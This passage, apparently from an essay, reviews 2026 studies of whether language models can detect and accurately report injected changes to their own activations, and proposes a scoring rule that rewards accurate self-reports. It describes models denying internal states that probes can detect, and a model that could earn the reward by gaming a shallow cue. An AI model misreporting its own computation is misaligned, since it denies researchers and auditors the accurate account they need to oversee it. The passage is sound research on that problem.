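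Later studies disagree about what such reports track. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) replicated the detection result in Qwen and Llama models, but the models often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept, with "apple" a common guess. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections. Even when given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they couldn't reliably distinguish the first two. The models may only have been detecting that something was unusual.

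In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found that eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, could not report changes to their own internal activity. Ferrara altered a layer's activations, an attention component or a sparse-autoencoder feature, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The probability that a model reported a change more strongly after a real alteration than after a sham one was 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations, probes detected them with 95.8% and 75% accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but the confidence it expressed carried some information, scoring 0.647 on the same scale.

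These results don't necessarily contradict Lindsey's. Ferrara tested much smaller models and different kinds of change, and Lindsey found the best performance in the most capable Claude models. But Ferrara's probes show that a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't report.

### How training changes the reports

Training can make this gap larger or smaller. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied injections, although its activations clearly showed signs of detecting them, which weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the share of injections it reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

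*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects injected concepts. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later "gate" features that otherwise produce the answer "no". The model names the concept using largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which may explain why models can detect an injection but name the wrong concept.

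The paper also compared successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base model and the version trained to imitate example answers could not distinguish injection trials from controls, but the model could after preference training with DPO. In smaller training runs, no single topic in the preference data was necessary for this ability, so developers had apparently improved these reports without rewarding introspection.

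Another part of the training seems to have made self-reports less accurate. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma3-27B, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Further training that favoured answers affirming thoughts or internal states also increased detection. The researchers suspect that models learn to deny having such states, and that this habit stops them from reporting what they detect. If they are right, rewarding models for the approved kind of answer suppressed accurate reports.

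### What would reward an accurate report?

When people or automatic graders score an explanation, they usually see the text but not the computation, so the payoff depends only on the report. Suppose graders approve of the carrying explanation 90% of the time and the two-route explanation 60% of the time. Training on their scores would favour the carrying explanation just as much whether or not the model carries.

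This problem is simpler than the fitness-beats-truth theorem's. An animal's payoff depends on the state of the world, so information about the world can help it choose. The score for a self-report doesn't depend on the computation the report describes, so information about that computation can't raise the score. An accurate report may still score higher if graders happen to prefer it. The shopping assistants trained on customers' immediate satisfaction had a similar incentive.

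A model's explanation of its answer can be useful without being accurate, depending on what the reader needs it for. The carrying method helps someone check that 36 and 59 make 95 more than a list of features for rough sizes and last digits would. Such an explanation resembles one of Hoffman's desktop icons, because it helps the user while hiding how the machine works. But it would mislead a researcher auditing the model, who needs to know how the model computed the sum.

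To reward accuracy, the score has to depend on what happened inside the network. Suppose a researcher alters the activations in half of all trials, and the model states a probability q that they did so. With y equal to 1 for an altered trial and 0 for any other, the reward could be

1 − (q − y)²

A model that always answers 0 scores 0.5 on average, one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.75, and one that uses its internal information to answer correctly every time scores 1. Like log loss, this rule gives a model its highest expected score when it reports the probability it actually assigns.

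Two studies suggest that models can learn to make such reports. After Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report alterations, it correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, even though the directions of the changes had not been used in its training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, training a single added vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false positives.

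This success may be narrow. Singh and colleagues note that a model could simply report an alteration whenever its activations became unusually large, without monitoring them in any richer sense. Such a model would earn full reward on these trials but could still wrongly say that it carried the 1 when adding numbers.

Rewarding accurate explanations of ordinary computations is harder, because researchers don't create those computations and have to work out what they are. For the addition problem, they could reward the model when its explanation matches the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found. But if that circuit merged two steps or left one out, the model would get more reward for repeating the mistake than for describing what it had done.
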